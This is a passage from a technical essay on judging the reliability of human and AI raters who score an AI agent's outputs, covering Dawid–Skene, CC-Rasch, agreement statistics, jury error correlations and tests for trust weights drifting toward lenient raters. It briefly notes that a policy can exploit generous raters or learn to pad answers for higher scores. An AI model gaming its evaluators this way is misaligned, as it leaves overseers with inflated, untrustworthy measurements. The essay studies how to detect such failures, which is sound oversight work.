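That gives 196 observed shares for 42 unknowns, but the shares alone can't determine the unknowns, because different values can produce the same shares. Suppose two writers are right 90% and 80% of the time, and a judge approves 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. The judge then approves 93.9% of the first writer's feedback and 91.8% of the second's. A judge with rates of 98.1% and 77.1% would approve the same shares if the writers were right 80% and 70% of the time. Every other judge's rates can shift in the same way, as long as none has to exceed 100%. Jain and colleagues' estimates also draw on human labels for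 some of the writers, which rules out such shifts.

Individual votes contain more information than averages, because they show which outputs each rater approved.

### Dawid–Skene

The Dawid–Skene method is the standard way to use that information. It began with clinicians who gave different diagnoses from the same medical chart, according to *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013). The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. With only good and bad outputs, the table comes down to the true approval rate $H_j$ and the false approval rate $F_j$. These are separate numbers, so the method can represent a lenient rater. It works as follows:

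1. Guess which outputs are good, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each rater approves the good outputs and how often the bad ones.
3. Use those rates, and the estimated share $\pi$ of good outputs, to recompute the odds that each output is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{\text{approvals}}\frac{H_j}{F_j}\prod_{\text{rejections}}\frac{1-H_j}{1-F_j}$$

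4. Return to step 2 with the new odds in place of the guesses, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Raters' scores can reveal leniency without any known answers. In one example, two raters are like A from the previous section (true and false approval rates of 84% and 16%), one is like B (98% and 50%), and half of the outputs are good. The first estimates of the false approval rate, based on the majority vote, are 43% for B and 8% for each of the others. The next round gives 45% and 11%, and further rounds move toward the true rates of 50% and 16%.

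This is possible because raters who respond to the same underlying quality agree in a particular pattern. Let $x_j$ be 1 if rater $j$ approves an output and 0 otherwise. If the raters' errors are independent given the truth, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=\pi(1-\pi)(H_i-F_i)(H_j-F_j)$$

The covariances between pairs of raters show their relative reliability, measured by Youden's index, but not their leniency. Estimating leniency also requires the raters' approval rates and how triples of raters vary together. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows that, with unlimited data, these three quantities determine the share of good outputs and how often each rater approves good and bad ones.

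Even then, one ambiguity remains, because the votes would be the same if "good" and "bad" were swapped throughout and every rater approved bad outputs more often than good ones. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) calls this a sign ambiguity. Assuming that most raters do better than chance removes it. Lenient raters usually do, and even C does, with approval rates of 93% for good outputs and 69% for bad ones.

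Raters' scores may still reveal the right labels when most raters are lenient. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a crowd in which most raters are spammers, and Dawid–Skene finds the right labels although majority voting fails. But Dawid–Skene is more sensitive than majority voting to a wrong model of the raters, according to the same paper. Dawid–Skene's key assumption is that raters' responses are independent given the true label (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). Lenient raters who are all fooled by the same thing violate this assumption.

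Suppose five raters judge 100 reports, of which only the 40 sound ones are good:

| Reports | Two accurate raters | Three lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 sound | Approve | Approve |
| 30 padded | Reject | Approve |
| 30 faulty | Reject | Reject |

The majority approves 70 reports. If those 70 are assumed to be the good ones, the three lenient raters look perfect and the two accurate raters look severe, because they approve only 57% of them, and the next round doesn't change this result. In reality, the lenient raters approve half of the bad reports.

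A different starting guess would not fix this. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) replaces the majority vote with a better first estimate, because the fit that Dawid–Skene maximises can have several peaks. Here, however, the highest peak is the wrong answer. Dawid–Skene treats raters' errors as independent, so labels that put two raters in error fit better than labels that put three in error. A large group with a shared weakness therefore becomes the standard for everyone else. This is also why Dawid–Skene did no better than a plain average in the ESA tests with 80% biased raters.

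*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid–Skene to AI judges, likewise decides which label means "correct" by agreement with the majority vote. *CARE* (2026) tries to relax the independence assumption by modelling influences that several judges share, such as a response's length or style, separately from quality. This can reveal that something besides quality affects the scores, but deciding which shared influence is quality still requires an assumption from outside the scores.

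### One ability or two

Dawid–Skene also ignores that some outputs are harder to judge than others. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds difficulty but gives each rater only one ability number. With $\alpha_r$ for the ability of rater $r$ and $\beta_i$ for how easy output $i$ is to judge,

$$P(\text{rater } r \text{ is right about output } i)=\sigma(\alpha_r\beta_i)$$

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that this forces a rater to be equally accurate on good and bad outputs of the same difficulty. Then $H=1-F$ and the criterion $c$ is zero, so GLAD in effect assumes that every rater is neutral. It could attribute an entire panel's mistakes on bad outputs to the difficulty of those outputs, but it could not represent one rater as more lenient than another.

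Suppose that 90% of outputs are good. Rater C judges about 87% of all outputs correctly and rater A about 84%, because C approves nearly everything. A single ability number that tracks overall accuracy would rank C above A, although C is half as sensitive. Trust weights set by such a number would increasingly favor lenient raters as the policy improved.

Singer and colleagues' own model, CC-Rasch (for Class-Conditional Rasch), gives each rater a separate ability for each true label $k$, and each output a matching difficulty:

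$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{true label } k)=\sigma(\alpha_{r,k}-\beta_{i,k})$$

At a difficulty of zero, A has an ability of about 1.7 on both good and bad outputs, while C has about 2.6 on good outputs and −0.8 on bad ones. The gap between C's two abilities indicates leniency. The model estimates abilities with the same alternating procedure as Dawid–Skene, and pulls each rater's abilities toward the crowd average. This is sensible when a rater has judged few bad outputs, but it can make an unusually lenient rater look more typical than they are.

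Singer and colleagues designed CC-Rasch for inspection work, where defects are rare and missing one has serious consequences. On 33 real crowdsourcing datasets, it consistently recovered the largest share of the rarest class and remained competitive on balanced accuracy. When a policy produces mostly good outputs, the bad ones are likewise the rare class. But CC-Rasch assumes that raters' errors are independent, so the three lenient raters in the table would also produce errors in its results.

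According to the same paper, majority voting works under these conditions only if raters are right often enough about each class separately. If some raters are right about bad outputs at least 75% of the time and the rest might always be wrong about them, the first group must make up more than two thirds of the panel. Jain and colleagues' judges are far from meeting this condition, since most of them rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and adding more judges like them would not help.

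### When two explanations fit the same scores

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that no statistic of the scores can always identify the honest raters. The setting is again a bandit problem with a hidden true reward. If the honest and biased raters swap roles, the scores stay the same but the best action changes.

Here is the argument with the padded report from the opening example, now scored by ten raters:

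| Report | Score from three raters | Score from seven raters | True quality if the three are honest | True quality if the seven are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Padded | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Better report | Sound | Padded | Sound | Padded |

Suppose seven raters score a padded report above an unpadded one, and three do the opposite. The seven may be lenient toward padding, or the three may be severe about it. The scores are the same in both cases, so every average, median, correlation and error-rate estimate is too. An agent that sees only the scores must choose the padded report with the same probability $q$ in both. If the reports differ in value by $\Delta$, its expected loss is $q\Delta$ when the three are right and $(1-q)\Delta$ when the seven are. In at least one case, the agent therefore expects to lose at least $\Delta/2$ each time it makes this choice.

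The argument is sound, but Ghasemi and Crowley's printed proof of it is flawed. They compare two cases. In case 0, action 1 is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}$ and action 2 is worth $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}$, and in case 1 the values are reversed. A minority $\alpha$ of raters report the truth. The biased majority report $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}$ for action 1 and $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}$ for action 2 in both cases. These are the true values in case 1, so all raters agree in case 1 but split in case 0, and the cases can be told apart from the scores. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\Delta=0.4$, the average score for action 1 is 0.38 in case 0 and 0.30 in case 1.

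The proof relies on a symmetry between the cases, which would require the biased scores to reverse as well. Reversing them doesn't fix the proof if the honest share stays the same, because action 1 would then get high scores from 20% of raters in case 0 and from 80% in case 1. The table above avoids this problem by using an honest share of 30% in one case and 70% in the other.

A different construction keeps the share of honest raters fixed. Two raters out of ten prefer action 1, two prefer action 2, and six give full marks to both. Either pair could be the honest one. In both cases the scores are identical and exactly 20% of the raters are honest, but the best action differs. So Ghasemi and Crowley's conclusion still holds, even for an agent that is given the number of honest raters.

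Outside knowledge can settle which group is right. If most raters are honest, the seven in the table are right. If raters are sometimes too generous but never too harsh, the three are right, because otherwise they would have scored the padded report five points too low. The second assumption is risky because 11 of the 12 essay judges in Sunkavalli's audit were stricter than the human reference. A single padded report of known quality would also settle the question.

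Ghasemi and Crowley's accompanying simulation shows a narrower result than the theorem. It had two honest raters, three who reversed the truth in half of the situations (a form of bias that takes more work to audit), and five "yes-men" who gave about 1.0 to every action. Agents that used the mean or the median of the scores failed, but that doesn't show that every score-only method would fail. The yes-men are easy to spot because their scores barely change from one action to the next. For the same reason, their scores cancel out when the actions' means are compared, so the three raters who reversed the truth caused the failure of the mean.

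### Consistency and agreement

Many developers check raters with simpler statistics, such as repeatability, which is whether a rater gives the same verdict when asked again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but clearly favoured responses in one position. When the judges saw each pair in both orders, the favoured position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons and 63% of Gemini's, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Position bias is different from leniency, but repeatability doesn't detect either, since a rater who approves everything is also perfectly repeatable.

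Internal consistency, which is how well the items on a checklist vary together, has a similar weakness because it mostly describes the set of answers rather than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* computed KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 short science answers. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its errors were lenient. Yet its KR-20 was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, changing only the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

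Agreement between raters can be high for trivial reasons. Two raters who each approve a random 96% of outputs agree on 92% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is zero for these two raters. Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice, because Norman and colleagues found that every judge's raw agreement with human labels on one popular benchmark exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. But kappa corrects only for chance, so the three lenient raters who approved every padded report still have a kappa of 1 with one another.

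Even close agreement with people, which seems safer than agreement among AI judges but requires some human scores, can leave a high risk of false findings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated judges with various biases scoring groups of equally good outputs. A statistical test at the usual level should give a false difference between such groups 5% of the time. On rating scales, the risk peaked when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect, and returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa did mean less risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%.

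The likely reason is that random noise hides a small bias. A judge who agrees closely with people has little noise, so any remaining bias produces a clear, repeatable difference. This matters in training, where the two groups might be outputs from before and after an update. If such a judge slightly prefers long answers, the scores could show a convincing improvement when the policy has only learned to write more.

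### How much a jury adds

Adding raters helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Their main panel used five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Its errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The number measures the precision of the panel's average vote and doesn't predict how accurate its majority will be.

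*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports the highest correlations. On a test of adversarial comparisons, juries of repeated samples from a single Qwen3 model had error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972. At 0.95, five such votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Juries sampled from MiniMax models had lower correlations, from 0.664 to 0.706. These figures come from one model voting repeatedly, so they are weak evidence about panels of different models. But the mixed juries in the paper also fell short of what independent errors would predict.

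More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies that were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker open models and three Gemini judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.4 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 93.3% to 91.5% on that dataset. On a second dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate than the original three, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

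To measure these correlations, a developer has to know which verdicts were errors, and that requires known answers. The votes alone show that judges agree, but not whether they share knowledge or a mistake. Even with known answers, the average error correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when a bias affected only a subgroup of judges, the average could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

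### What the scores are still good for

Scores alone can reveal a rater who doesn't distinguish between outputs. If one rater gives nearly the same score to every output while others see clear differences, the developer can give that rater little weight without knowing who is right about any particular output.

Raters' scores can expose a lenient minority if the rest of the panel is mostly accurate and doesn't share the minority's mistakes. Dawid–Skene or CC-Rasch will then estimate a higher false approval rate for the lenient raters. That estimate is best read as a comparison with the panel, so it is worth checking whether the raters who set the standard share a source of error, such as the same underlying model or prompt.

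Without known answers, raters' scores are most dependable for showing how a rater changes over time. Sunkavalli caught most version changes by having both versions score the same essays. Similarly, a developer can have every rater rescore a batch of old outputs at intervals, without showing the earlier scores. Because the outputs stay the same, a lasting rise in one rater's scores must come from the rater. Live scores cannot separate a more generous rater from a better policy, because either would raise them.

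If scores on the old batch hold steady while raters increasingly disagree about new outputs, the policy has started to produce outputs that they judge differently. It may be exploiting a weakness in the generous raters, or it may have improved in a way that the strict ones fail to recognise. The disputed outputs are the most useful to check against the truth. Some randomly chosen outputs should be checked too, because a mistake that every rater shares produces no disagreement.

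## Trust that rises with a rater's average score

A developer who logs trust weights and scores can check whether the raters who give the highest average scores also have the highest weights. This is the easiest of the three signs to measure because it needs no known answers or extra reviewers. Treating a positive correlation as leniency drift assumes that the raters score comparable outputs, so a higher average means a more generous rater. It also assumes that skill and generosity are unrelated among these raters, so weights that tracked skill alone would not correlate with the averages. If both assumptions hold, a correlation too large to be due to chance means that generosity itself raises the weights.

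Some algebra shows what each premise does. Let $q_m$ be the average quality of the outputs that rater $m$ scored and $\ell_m$ the rater's leniency in points, so that the average score is $\bar y_m=q_m+\ell_m$. Suppose that the trust weight depends on the rater's reliability $s_m$ and leniency, plus unrelated noise:

$$w_m=a\,s_m+b\,\ell_m+\text{noise}$$

The developer wants to know $b$, the amount of trust that a rater gains per point of leniency. The covariance between trust and average score is

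$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,\bar y)=b\operatorname{Var}(\ell)+a\operatorname{Cov}(s,\ell)+a\operatorname{Cov}(s,q)+b\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,q)$$

The last two terms vanish if every rater sees outputs of the same average quality, and the second term vanishes if skill and leniency are unrelated. If both conditions hold, only $b\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$ remains, which is positive only when leniency raises trust. If either fails, the extra terms can produce a correlation without any drift, or cancel one that drift would have caused.

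### Authors and their reviewers

People who receive ratings tend to trust generous raters. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to rate the quality of reviews of submitted papers on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants included 3,429 authors, who rated reviews of their own papers, and 4,311 people with no stake in the papers they were asked about, such as other reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues report in a conference abstract that authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended acceptance and 3.24 to reviews that recommended rejection.

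Reviews that recommend rejection might be worse, so the researchers compared 418 matched pairs. In each pair, the same author had rated one favourable and one unfavourable review of the same paper. The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two non-authors had also rated each review, and their average ratings of the two differed by no more than one point. Authors still rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average and preferred it in 82% of the pairs, counting ties as half.

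The matched reviews could still differ somewhat in quality, since the non-authors' average ratings could differ by up to a point. But the non-authors' ratings were not strongly related to what a review recommended, so there is little reason to think the favourable reviews were usually better. The participants were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences for anyone, and authors may behave differently when a reviewer's reputation is at stake.

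Similar results come from teaching. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) quotes earlier research in which instructors could often double their odds of a high evaluation by giving As instead of Bs or Cs. It also quotes a study in which teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse evaluations. A university that gave more influence to highly rated teachers would then favour the less effective ones.

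Authors can prefer a favourable review without being grateful for it, because an author who believes that a paper is good will think that a reviewer who rejects it has made a mistake. An agent that grades raters by their agreement with its own judgement has the same problem, even if it has no feelings about the outcome. The evidence from authors is much less relevant to weights learned from audits, because the agent's opinion does not affect those weights.

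Asking outsiders to rate the raters avoids this bias but can introduce another. Goldberg and colleagues also took ten reviews and padded them with repeated headings, copied abstracts and other filler, which raised their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people who had not seen the reviews to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. A system that learns trust from how convincing a rater's written feedback looks will probably give wordy raters more weight.

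Wang and colleagues propose a correction that uses something the organisers already know, namely the grade or decision that each person received. They model the rating that student $j$ gives to course $i$ as

$$y_{ij}=x_i+b_{ij}+z_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the quality of the course, $b_{ij}$ is the bias due to the student's grade, and $z_{ij}$ is noise. The method requires the bias to be at least as high for a student with a higher grade as for one with a lower grade, but it doesn't assume any particular size. Subject to that ordering, it chooses the qualities and biases that minimise

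$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-x_i-b_{ij})^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2$$

With a very large $\lambda$, the estimated biases shrink to zero and the result is a plain average of the ratings. With $\lambda=0$, the method attributes as much as it can to bias. A form of cross-validation sets $\lambda$ by testing each candidate value on held-out ratings.

A developer could apply the same correction to an agent's assessments of its raters, because the log records the score each rater gave. The correction works only if the raters' scores overlap. If one instructor gives only As and another only Cs, students' ratings can't show whether they prefer the first for the teaching or the grades.

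### Raters who see different outputs

Approval rates depend on the quality of the work as well as on the rater, so they can rank two raters' leniency in the wrong order. Rater A, the stricter of the two equally sensitive raters in the earlier examples, approves 77% of outputs when 90% are good. The more lenient rater B approves 74% when only half are good. A therefore looks more lenient than B, and a trust weight that favoured B for its leniency would correlate negatively with the approval rate.

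Such differences are likely in practice. Developers may send the hardest tasks to their best raters, and an agent usually does worse on hard tasks. The best raters would then have low averages, and even sound weights would correlate negatively with the scores. If the weights drifted toward lenient raters, that correlation could rise to zero, which would look harmless. Timing can matter too, because a rater who joins late in training scores the outputs of a better policy and so will have a higher average than an equally strict rater who has scored outputs from the start.

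One remedy is to assign outputs to raters at random, so that the work they see differs only by chance. Their approval rates can still differ noticeably. If two raters with identical standards each approve about 75% of outputs, the gap between their rates has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after 100 verdicts each, and about 2 points after 1,000. Developers should also compare raters over the same period, because the policy changes during training, and on the same kinds of task.

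Alternatively, raters can score some of the same outputs, an overlap the many-facet Rasch model also relies on. Suppose one rater gives 8 and 6 to outputs 1 and 2, and another gives 8 and 4 to outputs 2 and 3. The first rater has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the second gave two points more to output 2, the only one they both scored. The second rater is more generous and happened to see worse work.

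For larger panels, Goldberg and colleagues use a simpler model of the same kind:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of item $i$, $b_j$ is the generosity of evaluator $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that evaluation. They had assigned the reviews so that evaluators overlapped as much as possible. Among authors, the variance of $b_j$ was 78% of the variance in quality between reviews, compared with 43% to 46% for the other groups of evaluators. Evaluators thus differed substantially in generosity even after the model had adjusted for the items.

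A developer can replace the raw averages with the estimated $b_j$ before computing the correlation with trust. These estimates measure a rater's generosity only relative to the panel. The model also assumes that a rater is equally generous to every item. Authors in the same study violated this assumption by being especially generous to favourable reviews.

### When less skilled raters say yes more often

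Raters who give yes-or-no verdicts can violate the second premise even when they all see the same outputs and none of them is lenient. Suppose two raters have a neutral criterion, but one has a sensitivity of 2 and the other a sensitivity of 1. When 90% of outputs are good, the first approves 77% of outputs and the second 65%, because the less sensitive rater wrongly rejects more good work. Weights that correctly track skill will then rise with the approval rate. When only 10% are good, the order reverses, and the two approve 23% and 35%. Their approval rates are equal only when half the outputs are good.

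Raters may also choose their thresholds according to how well they can judge. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found evidence of this in radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses. After exclusions, their data covered 4.66 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration and 3,199 radiologists.

An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so assignment was close to random once Chan and colleagues had adjusted for the place and time. They checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted a pneumonia diagnosis but did little to predict which radiologist the patient got. A developer can run a similar check by testing whether an output's length, topic or date predicts whether it goes to a generous rater.

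The study estimated each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate. The miss rate was the share of all the radiologist's patients who left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

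Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, though they should have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* notes that some hospitals may have sent sicker patients to particular radiologists, which would raise both rates without any difference in skill. But the pattern was even stronger at the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists. Chan and colleagues also tried all 1,024 combinations of ten groups of control variables, and none brought the relationship close to zero.

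They then fitted a model with separate terms for skill and for preferences, meaning how a radiologist weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Giving every radiologist in the model the same skill reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about what radiologists perceive. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more doesn't depend on those assumptions, but it does require that cases were assigned to radiologists nearly at random.

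### A test of skill from approvals and mistakes

The comparison of diagnoses with misses carries over to raters of an agent's outputs. An approval corresponds to a diagnosis, and a wrongful rejection to a missed case. Let $\pi$ be the share of good outputs, which must be the same for both raters, and let $H$ and $F$ be a rater's true and false approval rates. The share of all outputs that the rater approves, $P$, and the share that the rater wrongly rejects, $R$, are

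$$P=\pi H+(1-\pi)F,\qquad R=\pi(1-H)$$

Two equally skilled raters can differ only in their thresholds. The one with the lower threshold approves more good outputs and more bad ones. Each additional approval of a good output prevents one wrongful rejection, and each additional approval of a bad output prevents none. So for raters 1 and 2 with equal skill,

$$-1\le\frac{R_1-R_2}{P_1-P_2}\le 0$$

If the ratio is positive, the rater who approves more also wrongly rejects more and must be less skilled. If it is below −1, the rater who approves more has avoided more wrongful rejections than the extra approvals could account for, and so is more skilled. Both conclusions assume that the raters can be ranked by skill, which isn't possible if one is better at recognising good outputs and the other at recognising bad ones.

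These are the rates for the three raters from the earlier examples when half of the outputs are good:

| Rater | Sensitivity | Outputs approved | Outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 7.9% |
| B | 2 | 74% | 1.1% |
| C | 1 | 81% | 3.3% |

C approves more than B and also wrongly rejects more, so the test correctly identifies C as less skilled. The ratio for A and B is about −0.28, which is consistent with their equal skill. But the ratio for A and C is about −0.15, so the test can't separate them even though A is twice as sensitive. C's threshold is so low that it avoids many of the wrongful rejections A makes.

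The test requires some later evidence of the truth. The hospitals got theirs when patients came back. A developer will more often learn about wrongful approvals, for example when approved code fails in use, while rejected outputs are thrown away without anyone checking whether they were good. Wrongful approvals are enough for the test. If $W$ is the share of all outputs that a rater wrongly approves, then $W=P+R-\pi$, so for two equally skilled raters, the difference in $W$ divided by the difference in $P$ must be between 0 and 1. A rater who approves more outputs but fewer bad ones is the more skilled.

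Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Arnold and others of American judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. The judges who released the most defendants had slightly lower crime rates than the stricter ones. If the judges saw similar defendants, this suggests that the lenient judges were somewhat better at telling who was safe to release. The radiologists who said yes more often, by contrast, were worse at their task.

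### Why the correlation can have either sign

Chan and colleagues' model explains why uncertain radiologists diagnose more. On average, the radiologists treated a missed case as 6.71 times as costly as a false alarm. A radiologist who can't read an X-ray clearly has more reason to fear a miss, and so diagnoses pneumonia on weaker evidence. Let $\alpha$ be the radiologist's skill, measured as the correlation between what the radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition, and let $\beta$ be the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The best threshold is

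$$\tau^*=\frac{\bar\nu-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)}{\alpha}$$

where $\bar\nu$ is the level of illness that counts as pneumonia and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Skill ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. With the average cost ratio and the study's estimate that 5.1% of patients had pneumonia, the formula gives a diagnosis rate of about 9.5% for the more skilled radiologist and 11.8% for the less skilled one.

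The direction depends on which mistake costs more. The table applies the formula to two raters with the same two levels of skill when half of an agent's outputs are good:

| Relative cost of mistakes | Approval rate at skill 0.93 | Approval rate at skill 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection 6.71 times as costly | 67% | 83% |
| Equal costs | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongful approval 6.71 times as costly | 33% | 17% |

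Raters who screen for dangerous instructions will probably consider a wrongful approval worse than a wrongful rejection. The less skilled among them should then be stricter, so sound trust weights will correlate positively with approval rates. A developer who mistook this correlation for leniency drift might reduce the weights of the best raters. Raters who give feedback on early drafts may worry more about discouraging a good idea, in which case sound weights should correlate negatively with approval rates.

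These predictions assume that raters know how skilled they are and set their thresholds accordingly, but real raters also differ for other reasons. In *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency*, Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova (2000) studied 111 students who evaluated their peers. More agreeable students gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.33) and more conscientious students gave lower ones (−0.37). These correlations don't establish that conscientious people also judge more accurately, but if they do, skilled human raters would tend to be stricter. Among Sachdeva and Boudol's AI raters, more capable models were more severe, but severity there meant being less likely to call a comment hateful.

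For the same reason, a correlation of zero doesn't clear the weights. Suppose that skill and leniency have a correlation of −0.5 among the raters, and that both are on scales with a variance of 1. If trust rises by 1 unit for each unit of skill and by 0.5 for each unit of leniency, the covariance between trust and average score is

$$0.5\times1+1\times(-0.5)=0$$

This assumes that every rater sees comparable outputs. The weights reward leniency half as strongly as skill, yet the correlation is exactly zero.

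A developer who finds a correlation could make all raters use the same threshold, but this may not improve outcomes. Chan and colleagues simulated this for the radiologists and found that even the best single threshold made outcomes slightly worse overall, because it led to fewer false alarms but more misses. Suiting the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped only a little. Combining the impressions of two randomly paired radiologists helped far more, closing 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. Chan and colleagues regard that figure as an upper bound because it assumes that the two radiologists make independent errors. Better information is likely to help more than equal approval rates for an agent's raters, too.

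### Panels are usually too small

Even where both premises hold, the correlation is hard to establish, since each rater contributes only one pair of numbers, a weight and an average. With $n$ raters, the usual test of a correlation $r$ uses

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

The smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 5% level falls slowly as the panel grows:

| Raters | Smallest significant correlation |
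|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

If the true correlation is 0.5, a panel of ten raters will produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 29 raters, more than most systems are likely to use. Collecting more scores from the same ten raters makes each rater's average more precise, but the sample size for the correlation is still ten.

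Repeating the calculation at every training step also doesn't help much. Trust weights change gradually, so successive correlations contain largely the same information, and each extra check adds some chance of a false alarm. AI raters built on the same model may also be similar in skill and generosity, in which case ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated raters would.

### Adding points to one rater's scores

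A more direct test is to change a rater's leniency and see what happens to the trust weight. It is a proposal that follows from the definitions of reliability and leniency, not an established method. The developer takes the log of a training run, adds a constant $\delta$ to every score from one rater, and recomputes the trust weights with everything else unchanged. Adding a constant leaves the rater's ranking of outputs intact, so the rater is exactly as reliable as before. Any change in the weight must therefore come from the change in leniency. In the notation used above, the test estimates $b$ directly:

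$$b\approx\frac{w_m(\delta)-w_m(0)}{\delta}$$

Both calculations use the same outputs, so it doesn't matter whether different raters saw comparable work. They also use the same rater, which removes any link between skill and generosity. The test works with a panel of two raters.

The result depends on the rule that updates trust. Yu's payoff rule from the first section rewards leniency if it is wrongly applied with ratings as the payoff. If two raters both give 6.5 on average, their weights stay at 0.5. If the first rater's scores are all one point higher, the averages become 7.5 and 6.5, with a baseline of 7. At Yu's learning rate of 0.4, the first rater's weight then rises to about 0.55 after the agent has consulted each rater once, and to about 0.88 after ten such rounds, even though the first rater's judgement is no better.

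Testing only one increase in a rater's scores can mislead when the rule compares scores with the truth. Suppose a strict rater scores two points below the truth and a second rater is exactly right. After one audit under Ghasemi and Crowley's rule, with $\eta=0.5$, the strict rater's weight is 0.27. Adding two points to the strict rater's scores makes them exactly right and raises the weight to 0.50. Adding four points instead makes them two points too high and leaves the weight at 0.27. A developer who tried only the two-point increase would wrongly conclude that the rule rewards leniency.

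Developers should therefore try several shifts, upward and downward, and look at the whole curve of weight against shift. If the weight keeps rising as the scores go up, the rule gives more weight to lenient raters. A peak suggests the rule gives the most weight to scores near a particular level, which is harmless if that level is correct but not if it is only what the other raters or the agent believe. A flat curve means constant leniency doesn't affect the weight, as would be the case if the rule used only each rater's ranking.

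The developer should test shifts of a realistic size, such as one and two points if the raters' estimated generosity differs by about two points. Multiplying $b$ by a rater's actual leniency gives a rough estimate of how much of that rater's weight is due to leniency. This helps the developer tell whether a rule that would reward leniency has already done so. A faulty rule does little harm while all the raters are equally generous, but the harm may begin as soon as a lenient rater joins.

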